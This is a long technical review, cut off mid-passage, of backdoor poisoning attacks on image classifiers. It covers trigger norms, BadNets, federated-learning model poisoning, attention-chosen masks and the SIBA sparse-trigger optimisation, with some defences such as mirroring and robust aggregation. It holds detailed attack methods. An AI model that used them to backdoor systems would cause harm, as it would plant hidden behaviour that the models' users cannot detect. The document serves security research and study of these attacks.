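# Backdoor triggers limited to a few changed inputs: how they are designed and whether they survive aggregation

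## Backdoor poisoning and how a trigger's size is counted

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model's training so that the model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer chosen by the attacker whenever an input contains a particular pattern. The pattern is called the trigger, and the chosen answer is the target label. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a well-known backdoored classifier of US road signs. It reads ordinary stop signs correctly but reports a speed limit when a stop sign has a certain sticker on it.

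A trigger can tint a whole image, warp it slightly, or change only a few pixels. A trigger of a few pixels is practical because a person can print it and stick it on an object. However, the attacker has to choose which pixels to change, which a whole-image tint does not require. Research on this problem has mostly used image classifiers. Some of it concerns federated learning, where many parties train one model together and the attacker's contribution is combined with everyone else's.

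### From a poisoned example to a triggered prediction

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Suppose an attacker wants the target label "airplane". They add the trigger to 500 training images and relabel those images as airplanes. The victim then trains a model on the whole set. Training reduces the average error over all the examples, and the trigger perfectly predicts the label of the 500 altered images, so the model learns to respond to it. If anyone later adds the same trigger to a photograph of a dog, the model will probably classify it as an airplane.

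Gu and colleagues illustrate why this is possible with two networks side by side, one that classifies images and one that only checks for the trigger and overrules the first when it finds it. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the architecture. Training on poisoned data instead finds weights that make a single network do both jobs.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input that someone alters at test time to fool an honestly trained model. Many tools for designing small triggers come from research on adversarial examples, but triggers are harder to design. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, point out that an adversarial change can suit one image, whereas a trigger has to work on a whole population of images. It also has to work on a model that the victim has yet to train.

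The poisoning rate, one of three numbers that describe how an attack went, is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, here 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. Gao and colleagues define it this way. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) divides by the number of clean examples instead, which gives 500 out of 49,500, or 1.01%. The difference is negligible at low rates but large when an attacker poisons half of a client's data, as in *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning* (Zhang, Gong and Reiter, 2024). The same data then count as 50% poisoned under the first definition and 100% under the second.

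Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker needs it to stay high because the victim will discard a model that performs poorly in testing.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model gives the target label. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) count only test inputs whose true label is something else. Without this restriction, a trigger with no effect would still score about 10% on CIFAR-10 if the target label were airplane, because 1,000 of the 10,000 test images are airplanes.

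### The mask and the values

Write an image as a list x of numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). A trigger then needs two more lists of the same length. The mask m consists of zeros and ones and marks the elements that the trigger changes. The list v holds the trigger values. In the replaced form, the triggered image is

x′ = x(1 − m) + vm,

with all multiplication element by element. Where m is 0 the original number survives, and where m is 1 the trigger value takes its place. With x = (0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9), m = (0, 1, 0, 1) and v = (0, 1, 0, 0), the result is x′ = (0.2, 1, 0.4, 0). Zhang and colleagues write the same operation with a matrix that has k ones on its diagonal, where k is the number of entries they intend to alter. That k is the trigger budget.

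In the added form, the triggered image is

x′ = x + t,

where t = mv, so t is zero wherever the mask is zero. Gao and colleagues use this form. Dunnett and colleagues sort published attacks along the same line: a pasted patch belongs with the replaced form, and a faint picture laid over the whole image belongs with the added form.

The two forms behave differently from image to image. A replaced patch looks the same on every image, but the change it makes depends on the values it replaces. In the example above, the changes are +0.3 and −0.9, but on an image whose second element was already 1, that element would not change. *Fast LapSum* (2026) notes that, for this reason, an attack that selects exactly K pixels can change fewer than K, so the budget is an upper limit.

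An added trigger makes the same change everywhere unless the sum falls below 0 or above 1 and the software clips it. Clipping can make large changes much less effective. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) tested a method for making adversarial examples that fooled a classifier on almost every image while altering 0.037% of the pixels on average. Clipping the pixels to the valid range reduced its success rate to 13%. Clipping removes far less from an added trigger that changes each element by 0.03.

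The mask m determines both the location and the shape of the trigger, so neither has its own variable. In a 5 by 5 image, a mask with four ones in a 2 by 2 block at the top left gives a small square trigger. Moving the block to the bottom right changes the location but not the shape, while spreading the four ones along a diagonal changes the shape too. An attacker who fixes m by hand and then optimises v is choosing only the colours of the pixels in a fixed patch. If the attacker optimises m as well, the trigger may turn out to be scattered pixels with no outline.

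### Four ways to measure a trigger

How large is a trigger? The usual answers are norms of the change t:

- The L0 norm is the number of non-zero entries.
- The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value.

For t = (0, 0.6, 0, 0, −0.2, 0, 0.3, 0), the L0 norm is 3. The L1 norm is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1. The squares are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.09, which add up to 0.49, so the L2 norm is 0.7. The L-infinity norm is 0.6. (Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm. Doubling t doubles the other three numbers and leaves this one at 3. Everyone uses the name anyway.)

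A trigger can be small by one of these measures and large by another. If s entries all change by the same amount a, then for any p above zero the Lp norm is a·s^(1/p), a formula that appears in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019). Here it is applied to two invented triggers on a grey image of 1,024 pixels:

| Norm | 9 pixels, each changed by 0.8 | All 1,024 pixels, each changed by 0.03 |
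|---|---|---|
| L0 | 9 | 1,024 |
| L1 | 7.2 | 30.72 |
| L2 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | 0.8 | 0.03 |

The patch is smaller than the tint in L0 and L1 but larger in L2 and L-infinity. Published triggers differ in a similar way. Gao and colleagues measured a BadNets-style checkerboard patch at 9 in L0 and 0.81 in L-infinity. Another attack, which blends a faint cartoon picture over the whole image, measured 1,020 in L0 and 0.19 in L-infinity.

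L0 is a poor guide to what a person will notice. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, show an image in which changing 0.04% of the pixels fools the classifier, but the changed pixels are plainly visible because an L0 limit doesn't restrict how much each pixel changes. L2 can also mislead. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) reports that a working image-wide trigger needs a smaller L2 norm than a working sparse one. A sparse trigger is therefore smaller in L0 but larger in L2 than an image-wide one, and which counts as stealthier depends on what the defender can see.

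A trigger's L0 norm also depends on whether pixels or channel values are counted. A 32 by 32 colour image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. Croce and Hein count a pixel once if any of its three channels changes. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* treats every channel value as a separate dimension. A 3 by 3 patch that changes every channel therefore has an L0 norm of 9 by the first method and 27 by the second.

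A paper can mix the two conventions. Gao and colleagues define the L0 norm over the entries of a vector, but the figures they report for 32 by 32 colour images stop at 1,024, so they must be counting pixels. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by giving the mask one entry per pixel and the trigger one value for each channel of each pixel. For a 32 by 32 colour image, a budget of 25 pixels covers 2.4% of the pixels and lets the attacker set 75 numbers, while a budget of 25 channel values covers 0.8% of the channel values and lets the attacker set 25. Comparing two attacks at k = 25 therefore requires checking which unit each one uses.

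### Why attackers rank pixels instead of trying every mask

A budget of 25 pixels out of 1,024 allows "1,024 choose 25" possible masks, or about 8.7 × 10^49. A computer that tested a billion masks a second would need around 3 × 10^33 years to try them all. If the budget counts channel values instead, there are "3,072 choose 25" masks, or about 10^62. The attacker must also choose values for each mask.

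Properly testing even one backdoor trigger requires poisoning a training set and training a model from scratch, because whether the trigger works depends on the model the victim will train on data containing it. Gao and colleagues formulate the trigger search as a nested problem, with model training inside the search. They score candidate triggers on a surrogate model, an already trained stand-in for the victim's, instead of solving the nested problem directly.

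That removes the training but leaves the 10^50 masks. Modas and colleagues note that finding the fewest pixels that change a classifier's answer is NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time. Ordinary gradient descent does not help directly, because it needs a quantity that changes smoothly. An entry's contribution to the L0 norm jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the entry leaves zero, then stays flat however far the entry moves.

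Researchers on adversarial examples have found several ways around this. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count with a smooth approximation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) starts with every pixel free to change and freezes the unimportant ones a few at a time. Croce and Hein use no gradients. They change one pixel at a time to each of the eight extreme colours, which takes 8,192 trial images for a 32 by 32 picture, and then combine the promising changes at random.

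The designers of sparse triggers have mostly preferred something simpler, top-k selection, which means ranking the input elements by the size of a gradient and keeping the k largest. The reasoning goes like this. Let the loss be a number that falls as the model's output moves towards the target label, and let g be its gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each input element. For a small change t,

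loss(x + t) ≈ loss(x) + g₁t₁ + g₂t₂ + … + gₙtₙ.

If at most k entries may change, each by at most ε, the sum on the right is lowest when the attacker takes the k entries with the largest absolute gradients and moves each by ε against the sign of its gradient. With g = (−0.2, 0.9, 0.1, −0.7), k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the second entry and raises the fourth, for a predicted drop of 0.16. Ranking the entries this way gives the exact optimum for the approximate loss without any search, and one backward pass through the network computes all of g.

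A trigger has to work on many images, so Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both sum the gradients over a set of images before taking absolute values. An element that helps on half the images and hurts equally on the other half then scores near zero, as it should for a trigger that makes the same change to every image.

The gradient only approximates the effect of changing a pixel, and it may be a poor predictor when the change is large, such as from 0.1 to 1. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well it predicts that effect for adversarial examples under a pixel budget. Partway through a search on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five models for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the correlation ranged from −0.21 to 0.04, making the predictions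 useless.

The sign of the gradient was more reliable. On the same nine CIFAR-10 models, it picked the best of the eight extreme colours for a pixel 26% to 36% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. These experiments altered one image at a time, and summing over many images may reduce some of the error, so the figures do not transfer directly to triggers. They do suggest treating top-k selection as a low-compute heuristic that should work better when each pixel changes only slightly.

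### A round of federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, which may be phones or whole organisations. Zhang and colleagues describe a round in four steps. A central server sends the current global model to the participating clients. Each client trains that model on its own data. It then subtracts the received model's parameters from the trained model's parameters and sends the difference, called the model update, to the server. The server combines the updates into a new global model, and the next round begins.

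The plainest way to combine them is a weighted average. If client i has nᵢ of the n training examples and sends the update uᵢ, the server turns the old global model G into

G′ = G + (n₁/n)u₁ + (n₂/n)u₂ + …

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) presents the FederatedAveraging algorithm, which averages the clients' models instead of their updates. The result is the same because the averaging weights add up to 1.

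Averaging dilutes a malicious client's update, but the client can counter this by scaling the update up. For example, suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data. For one parameter, nine honest clients send +0.1 and a malicious one sends −0.5. The average is +0.04, so the honest clients still set the direction. If the malicious client multiplies its update by ten and sends −5, the average becomes −0.41.

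The same is true for any number of clients. If the server gives a client the weight a, and the other clients' weighted updates add up to R, the client can make the total equal any U it chooses by sending (U − R)/a, provided it knows or can guess R. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves that no linear combination of updates withstands even one "Byzantine" worker, meaning a participant that may send anything.

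Robust aggregation means combining updates by rules that try to limit this influence. A server that took the median of the ten numbers above would get +0.1 in both cases. Other rules shrink, down-weight or discard updates that look out of place. Zhang and colleagues stress that such rules depend on malicious updates looking different from honest ones. An update of −5 stands out among updates of +0.1, but the rules may miss a malicious update that resembles the honest ones.

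In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples and runs the ordinary training code. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure or the submitted update, for example by multiplying the update by ten or by adding a penalty during training that keeps it close to the honest ones. Many attacks combine the two. Lian and colleagues examined nineteen studies of backdoors that several clients plant together. They classified twelve as relying on poisoned data alone, one on manipulated updates alone, and six on both.

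Zhang and colleagues regard data poisoning as the main threat to federated systems because a server can require clients to use trusted execution environments, protected hardware that lets it verify that a client ran the approved training code. This hardware can stop a client from multiplying its update, but it cannot detect whether someone put a sticker on a road sign before a car photographed it. The argument is strongest where clients have such hardware. Without it, attackers can still use model poisoning, which is more powerful. An attacker restricted to data has to accept whatever update honest training produces, and so can improve only the trigger and the poisoned examples.

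Federated training also continues after the attacker leaves. Lian and colleagues reserve "persistence" for the attack success that remains after malicious updates stop and only benign rounds follow. A high ASR measured during poisoning shows what they call "exposure", and it may fade once the poisoning stops.

### Where the attacker stands

Published attacks place the attacker in one of three positions, and a result from one of them may mean little in another.

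A data supplier publishes or contributes training examples but has no further control over training. In Gao and colleagues' version, this attacker can alter a small part of the training set but doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm or training objective. The attacker therefore relies heavily on a surrogate model, and the trigger must transfer from it to a model the attacker never sees.

An attacker who controls training has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues imagine a user who sends an architecture and a dataset to an outside company and gets back trained weights. The company can poison the data, change the learning rate, or set the weights by hand. It only has to keep the architecture and reach the accuracy the user requires on a private validation set. Someone who uploads a pretrained model for others to adapt has much the same freedom. Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey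 in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights.

The malicious client falls somewhere between the two. It controls its own data and perhaps its own training code, but the server mixes its update with many others and may discard it. Unlike the supplier of data, it receives all the parameters of the current global model every round, so it can compute gradients on the model it is attacking and design a new trigger each time.

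## Early triggers: fixed patches, an L0 penalty and attention masks

The first published triggers were patches that researchers drew by hand. By 2019 researchers were using an optimiser to choose both the pixels and their values, and by 2022 attackers were alternating between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the backdoored model. All three designs assume that the attacker trains or retrains the model before the victim gets it, but only the last depends on that control throughout.

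### A bright pixel in a dark corner

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which gives an L0 norm of 1 out of a possible 784. The other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same corner. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so an ordinary digit could not set off the backdoor.

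They added triggered copies of randomly chosen digit images to the training set, gave the copies the attacker's labels, and retrained a small convolutional network whose clean accuracy was 99.5%. In one version of the attack, the network had to classify triggered images of one digit as another specific digit, and they ran this for all 90 ordered pairs. In the other, the label of every triggered digit increased by one, so a triggered 3 was labeled as a 4.

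With the single pixel, at most 0.09% of triggered images missed the attacker's label for every pair, so the ASR was at least 99.91%. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell slightly. The second version is harder because the network has to recognize both the digit and the trigger, but the average error on triggered images was still only 0.56%. On clean images it was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor.

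The one-pixel trigger works so well partly because the images are from MNIST. No clean digit has an isolated bright dot in that corner, so a network can learn to detect one without getting worse at reading digits. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to detect only the trigger. In a photograph, any pixel may be bright, so a lone bright pixel in the corner is much weaker evidence of tampering.

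The single pixel was also expensive to teach. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, repeated both attacks for one pair of digits, turning 4s into 7s:

| Trigger | Share of the source digit's images poisoned | Passes through the training data | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 50% | 80 | 99.49% |
| Four-pixel pattern | 10% | 5 | 99.19% |

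Adding three pixels to the trigger cut the poisoned share to a fifth and the training time to a sixteenth. The table has only two rows, both for one pair of digits, so it can't show how the trade-off varies across trigger sizes. Consistent with this result, *SoK: A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023) found that trigger size affects the ASR more than the poisoning rate does. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, poisoning more data helped when the trigger size was 4% but made little difference when the trigger was large.

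Gu and colleagues also report that in some runs they had to change the training settings before the training error would converge. Their attacker could do this because it was hired to train the model. An attacker who only supplies data can't change those settings, so the MNIST figures are closer to an upper bound on that attacker's results than a prediction of them.

In their second experiment, Gu and colleagues used photographs of US road signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They scaled the sticker with the sign, so its position was fixed relative to the sign, not the image frame. The backdoored detectors classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with these respective stickers as speed-limit signs. Their average clean accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor.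 Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

This time they found no early filters dedicated to the trigger, but they did find groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present. Some of the effect survived when they retrained the final layers on Swedish signs. The resulting model classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. The sticker alone explains little of this drop, because a model that started from a US network without the backdoor classified 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of triggered ones correctly.

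Gu and colleagues chose the location, shape and values of the BadNets trigger by hand. They set out to show that a backdoor was possible, and they did. They did not try the same pixel elsewhere, or the same number of pixels in another arrangement, so their results do not show whether the bottom right corner was a good choice.

### Moving the patch after training

A fixed patch covers the same pixels in every poisoned image, so the model can learn the patch's position as well as its pattern. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested how much the position matters. They backdoored VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 using a 3 by 3 square of black and grey pixels, then moved the square on the test images without changing the trained models.

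The square had an ASR of 100% in its original place, but moving it by two or three pixels cut that to below 50%. The move changed which pixels the mask covered, while the square's shape, values and L0 norm stayed the same. A 3 by 3 square keeps only three of its nine original pixels when it moves two pixels sideways, and none when it moves three.

They also left the square in place and changed its grey pixels, which had the value 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Darker pixels made the attack fail quickly, while brighter ones had no effect. If the model had memorised the exact values, brighter pixels would have weakened the attack too, so it seems to have learned something looser, perhaps a minimum contrast between the grey pixels and the black ones.

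This fragility suggests that altering every image before classifying it could be a simple defence. Mirroring the image moves a patch from the right-hand corner to the left-hand one. Mirroring cut the ASR of the BadNets attack from 100% to 1.1% on VGG-19 and 0.8% on ResNet-34, and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on either network. Shrinking the image and padding it back to its original size did nearly as well against the trigger but lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points on VGG-19 and 2.7 on ResNet-34. Mirroring failed against another attack in the same comparison, whose ASR stayed above 95% on both networks, but shrinking and padding reduced it to below 5%.

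An attacker can respond by applying random transformations to the poisoned images during training, so that the trigger appears in many positions and sizes. Li, Zhai and colleagues report that this makes the attack much more robust and gets it past their own defence. The fragility therefore comes from training on a single position, and a defender who relies on mirroring assumes that the attacker did not vary it. The researchers link the same point to printed triggers, since a camera will rarely capture a sticker at exactly the distance and angle used in training.

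Here too, a person chose the trigger's location, shape and values. The experiment measures what happens when the trigger at test time doesn't match the one in training. It doesn't test whether some locations are easier to learn than others, which would require training a separate model for each location. *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics* compared trigger positions and found that performance varied between them. This is slightly surprising, because a convolutional network applies the same filters all over the image, so in principle a pattern's position should not matter. The paper suggests that these networks sometimes use absolute position anyway. If so, an attacker can benefit from choosing the location carefully.

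### Growing a trigger from noise

Li, Xue and colleagues proposed two methods for making triggers meant to escape people's notice. One hides a text string in the least significant bits of the pixel values, which changes many pixels by tiny amounts. The other uses an optimiser to turn random noise into a trigger, and one version limits the trigger's L0 norm.

Li, Xue and colleagues' method builds on the earlier Trojaning attack, which looks for a trigger that strongly excites a chosen neuron in a trained network. Because the network already responds to the trigger, retraining only has to connect that response to the target label. The Trojaning triggers were conspicuous, so the new method adds a penalty on the trigger's size.

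The attacker first chooses a neuron. In the ResNet-18 networks that Li, Xue and colleagues attacked, the last layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. If three neurons have weights of 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4 for the label "airplane", the attacker picks the second, because exciting it raises the airplane score the most. The researchers found that using only the neuron with the largest weight was enough.

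Now let t₀ be the starting noise, t the trigger, and A(t) the activation of the chosen neuron when the network receives t as its input. With a single neuron, the optimiser tries to make the following quantity small:

θ·|A(t) − c·A(t₀)| + λ·‖t‖

The first term is the distance between the neuron's activation and a target, which is c times the activation that the original noise produced. The second term is the L2, L0 or L-infinity norm of the trigger. θ and λ weight the two terms.

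The two terms conflict because a stronger activation usually requires a larger trigger. Li, Xue and colleagues therefore prioritized the activation first and then the norm, stopping once the norm fell to a preset threshold. Lowering this threshold makes the trigger harder for people to notice but also harder for the network to learn.

The attacker then adds the trigger to some training images, relabels them, and retrains the network on the mixture, keeping the trigger fixed.

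During optimisation, the network's only input is the trigger, but in the attack the trigger must work on top of a photograph. Li, Xue and colleagues checked this on 10,000 test images. In the backdoored model, adding an L0 trigger of norm 25 raised the chosen neuron's average activation from 0.31 to 0.99, so the response carries over to real images, at least after retraining.

### Dropping pixels one at a time

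Gradient descent can reduce the L2 norm because it falls smoothly as the trigger shrinks. The L0 norm has no useful gradient, so Li, Xue and colleagues replaced the L0 penalty with a process of elimination similar to the one in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

The mask starts as all ones, so the optimiser can change every pixel. It adjusts them all to bring the neuron closer to its target, then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the change in that pixel by the gradient there. It permanently removes the pixel that contributed least, then repeats these steps with the remaining pixels until only the permitted number is left.

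Suppose three pixels have changed by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and the gradients at those pixels have sizes 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. The products are 0.05, 0.18 and 0.20. The first pixel has the smallest product, so it is removed. It changed the most, but the neuron hardly responds to it.

On a 32 by 32 image, getting down to five pixels takes about a thousand rounds of removal, each with its own optimisation. Top-k selection would rank the pixels once and keep the best five. The slower method has an advantage because the remaining pixels are readjusted after each removal, so a pixel that was useful only in combination with a discarded one will rank low in a later round. The method is still greedy, since a pixel removed early cannot return even if it would have suited the final set.

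In the L0 attack, the optimiser set the trigger's location, shape and values together. People still chose the rule for picking neurons, the target activation and the number of pixels to keep. This budget counts each pixel once, regardless of how many of its channel values change.

Li, Xue and colleagues tested L0 limits between 1 and 5 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). On CIFAR-100, the ASR rose with the number of pixels and reached 100%, and the single-pixel trigger reduced clean accuracy the most, by 0.58 percentage points from a baseline of 73.44%. The ASR of the L0 triggers exceeded 90% after a few passes through the training data, while the L2 triggers needed more than ten.

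Li, Xue and colleagues attribute the fact that a few pixels are easier to learn than a faint pattern over the whole image to the regular shapes of the L0 triggers. That explanation is doubtful, because nothing in the elimination process favours a regular shape. A simpler explanation may be that the L0 trigger was stronger, since an L0 limit lets the remaining pixels be very bright or very dark. When they compared their triggers with the Trojaning attack, the L0 trigger had a larger L2 norm than the L2 trigger (24.0 against 20.0) and a higher ASR (99.77% against 96.44%).

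The stronger trigger is also easier to see. One of their measures, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person, with 0 meaning identical. On CIFAR-10, the five-pixel trigger scored 0.031, compared with 0.016 for an L2 trigger and 0.041 for the Trojaning trigger. Li, Xue and colleagues also acknowledge that Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for small triggers, could still recover an L0 trigger that worked on images of every class.

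The experiments do not compare the trigger with the same number of pixels in random positions, so it is unclear how much of its success came from the thousand rounds of elimination and how much from having five strong pixels anywhere. The attacker also designs the trigger on the same network that they later retrain, so the experiments do not test whether it would work for an attacker who only supplies data and cannot see the victim's network.

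### Choosing the mask from attention maps

In *ATTEQ-NN*, presented at the 2022 NDSS security conference, Gong, Chen and colleagues asked where the trigger should go. They write that, as far as they know, all earlier attacks had used a fixed mask, usually a square in a corner. That overlooks the L0 trigger of Li, Xue and colleagues, whose paper they cite. Gong and colleagues' way of choosing the mask was still new, and they tested it against a corner square, a kind of comparison the earlier work lacked.

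Their attacker is a dishonest model vendor who controls the training process, a much stronger position than that of someone who only supplies data.

To make the mask, the attacker trains a second network, a residual attention network, on the same task. Each of its attention modules multiplies the image features T by 1 + S, where S is a learned weight for each position. Positions with larger weights contribute more to the output. The final module's weights, stretched to the size of the image, form an attention map. For an image of a deer, the map would probably have high values around the antlers.

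The attacker computes these maps for a sample of clean images with the target label, averages them, and picks the map closest to the average. The pixels with the highest weights in that map become the mask, so a budget of nine pixels keeps the top nine. This resembles top-k selection, except that the ranking uses attention weights instead of gradients. All triggered images share the same mask.

Gong and colleagues point out that the chosen pixels need not touch. For 32 by 32 images, however, the attention map has only 8 by 8 cells before it is stretched, so each cell covers a block of 4 by 4 pixels. Neighbouring pixels will therefore tend to have similar weights, and a small mask will probably form one or two clumps.

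Researchers disagree about where to place a trigger. BadNets put it in a part of the image that the classifier did not otherwise use, so nothing competed with it. Gong and colleagues argue for a place that already has a large influence on the classifier's answer, because changing important pixels is more likely to change the prediction. Both arguments sound reasonable, and deciding between them requires an experiment.

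Their experiment compared three versions of the attack, with triggers that completely covered the original pixels. The first used a square in the bottom right corner and optimised only its values. The second used the attention mask and optimised the values for that mask. The third also optimised the trigger and the model in turn. The ASRs on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Trigger size | Corner square | Attention mask | Attention mask, with trigger and model optimised in turn |
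|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 44.9% | 55.6% | 81.3% |
| 4 pixels | 58.3% | 95.6% | 99.4% |
| 9 pixels | 91.0% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| 16 pixels | 95.6% | 98.1% | 99.8% |

The attention mask helped at every size, most at four pixels, where it added 37 percentage points. By 16 pixels there was little room for improvement. For most of the table, it is impossible to separate the effect of location from that of shape, because the attention mask changes both.

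The single-pixel row is the exception because one pixel has no shape to choose, so the difference between the first two columns must come from the location and the values fitted to it. That difference was 10.7 points on CIFAR-10, 10.5 on a small set of flower photographs, 9.0 on GTSRB and 1.9 on CIFAR-100. Location therefore seems to matter, and on these datasets a pixel in the important part of the image worked better than one in the less important corner.

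How much placement matters is less certain. The flower test set has only 200 images, so the 10.5-point difference there amounts to 21 images. On GTSRB, the corner square scored 78.7% with one pixel but 75.0% with four, although a larger trigger should do better, which suggests that differences of a few points could be noise. Gong and colleagues also compared the attention mask with only one alternative, the corner, and a pixel chosen at random from the middle of the image might also have beaten it.

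### Optimising the trigger and the model in turn

The last column of the table depends on the attacker's control over training. In BadNets and in the regularised attack, the attacker finishes the trigger before backdoor training begins. Gong and colleagues alternate between adjusting the trigger and training the model. With the model fixed, they adjust the trigger values to increase the attack's success while limiting how visible the trigger is. With the trigger fixed, they retrain the model on triggered and clean images. The best trigger for the retrained model is slightly different, so they repeat both steps until neither the trigger nor the model changes much.

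A single ranking by attention sets the mask's location and shape at the start, and the mask stays fixed after that. An optimiser chooses the trigger's values together with the model's weights. The 2019 L0 trigger was more thoroughly optimised in that respect, because its mask and values developed together.

Alternating helped most with the smallest trigger. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ASR by nearly 26 points with a one-pixel trigger, more than twice the gain from the attention mask, but by less than two points with a 16-pixel trigger. A very small trigger has few values to adjust, so it makes sense that adapting the model to it would help most.

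The complete attack also uses only clean images in every other training round. With nine pixels on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 89.07% to 90.23% and barely changed the ASR.

None of this is available to a data supplier, who must choose a trigger before the victim starts training and cannot change it afterwards. A supplier with enough similar data to train an attention network could copy the attention mask, but Gong and colleagues did not test that case. Their results for the mask come from a model that the attacker retrained with the finished trigger.

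They also compared the complete attack with BadNets, using 16-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10. When 3% of the retraining data carried the trigger, BadNets had an ASR of 10.3% and their own attack had 86.8%. At 5%, the figures were 93.9% and 97.3%. Their ASR formula counts test images that already belong to the target label, so 10% on CIFAR-10 means that the trigger had no effect. The optimised trigger's advantage was therefore very large at 3% and small at 5%. The sudden jump in BadNets' ASR suggests that the exact threshold depends on how they retrained the model.

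For these comparisons, Gong and colleagues made their own trigger partly transparent, so that it blended with the pixels underneath. Fifty volunteers looked at pairs of images and said whether either one contained a trigger. They were right 45% of the time for this attack, which is no better than guessing, and 93% of the time for BadNets. The researchers also printed some images with fully opaque triggers and photographed them with a phone under different lighting and from different angles. The ASR stayed above 37.78%, far below the same attack's rate on digital images but still high enough to matter on a road sign.

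Transparency reduces the change to each pixel without altering the number of pixels changed, and it greatly weakened the smallest triggers. On CIFAR-10, the complete attack with a single opaque pixel had an ASR of 80.3%. At a transparency of 0.4, which keeps 40% of the original pixel, the ASR fell to 15.5%, not far above the 10% of a trigger with no effect. A four-pixel trigger at the same transparency still reached 95.6%.

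## SIBA: choosing a few pixels and changing each only slightly

Unlike Gong and colleagues' attacker, a data supplier can't retrain the model to suit a weak trigger, so the trigger has to be easy for an unknown model to learn. Gao and colleagues designed a trigger for this attacker that may change at most k pixels, and they added the restriction that each change must be slight. They call the method SIBA, short for sparse and invisible backdoor attack.

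The SIBA paper argues that earlier triggers were either sparse or hard to see, but not both. Scattering a faint pattern over randomly chosen pixels, the simplest way to get both properties, often fails, especially on larger images, so SIBA optimises which pixels to change as well as their values.

### A search with model training inside it

Let t be the trigger, y* the target label, and w the weights that the victim ends up with after training. The attacker's problem has two levels:

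minimise over t: the sum of L(w, x + t, y*) over a set of images x,

where w minimises the training loss on the clean and poisoned examples together,

subject to ‖t‖₀ ≤ k and ‖t‖∞ ≤ ε.

L is the loss for the target label, and the last line holds the limits on the trigger's L0 and L-infinity norms.

Because w depends on t, every change to the trigger requires retraining the victim model. Gao and colleagues update the trigger 200 times, and their CIFAR-10 victims train for 100 passes through the data. Retraining after every update would take 20,000 passes, and the attacker would still have to guess the victim's architecture and training settings.

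SIBA therefore replaces w with the weights of a clean surrogate model, which the attacker trains once and then keeps fixed. The trigger no longer affects the weights, so a single backward pass gives the gradient. A malicious client in federated learning can use the current global model instead, as in DPOT, an attack by Zhang and colleagues.

With this substitution, the attacker looks for a faint, sparse pattern that already pushes a model trained on clean data towards the target label on many different images. Researchers on adversarial examples call such a pattern a universal perturbation. It may push the surrogate only part of the way, in which case the poisoned examples have to train the victim to respond to it reliably. A model that already weakly associates the pattern with the label should need fewer examples to learn the rest. This is a plausible reason for the method to work, but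 Gao and colleagues rely on experiments, rather than a proof, to show that a good trigger for the surrogate is also a good trigger for the victim.

### Step, clip and select

The search starts from a trigger of all zeros. In each iteration, the attacker draws a batch of images and computes g, the gradient of their summed loss with respect to the trigger. The update then has four parts:

1. In every fifth iteration, the attacker refreshes the mask m by top-k selection on |g|.
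2. Each entry of t moves by αε in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the opposite of the sign of its gradient.
3. Any entry that has gone beyond ε or −ε returns to that limit.
4. The attacker multiplies t by m, which resets every unselected entry to zero.

Parts 2 to 4 fit in one line:

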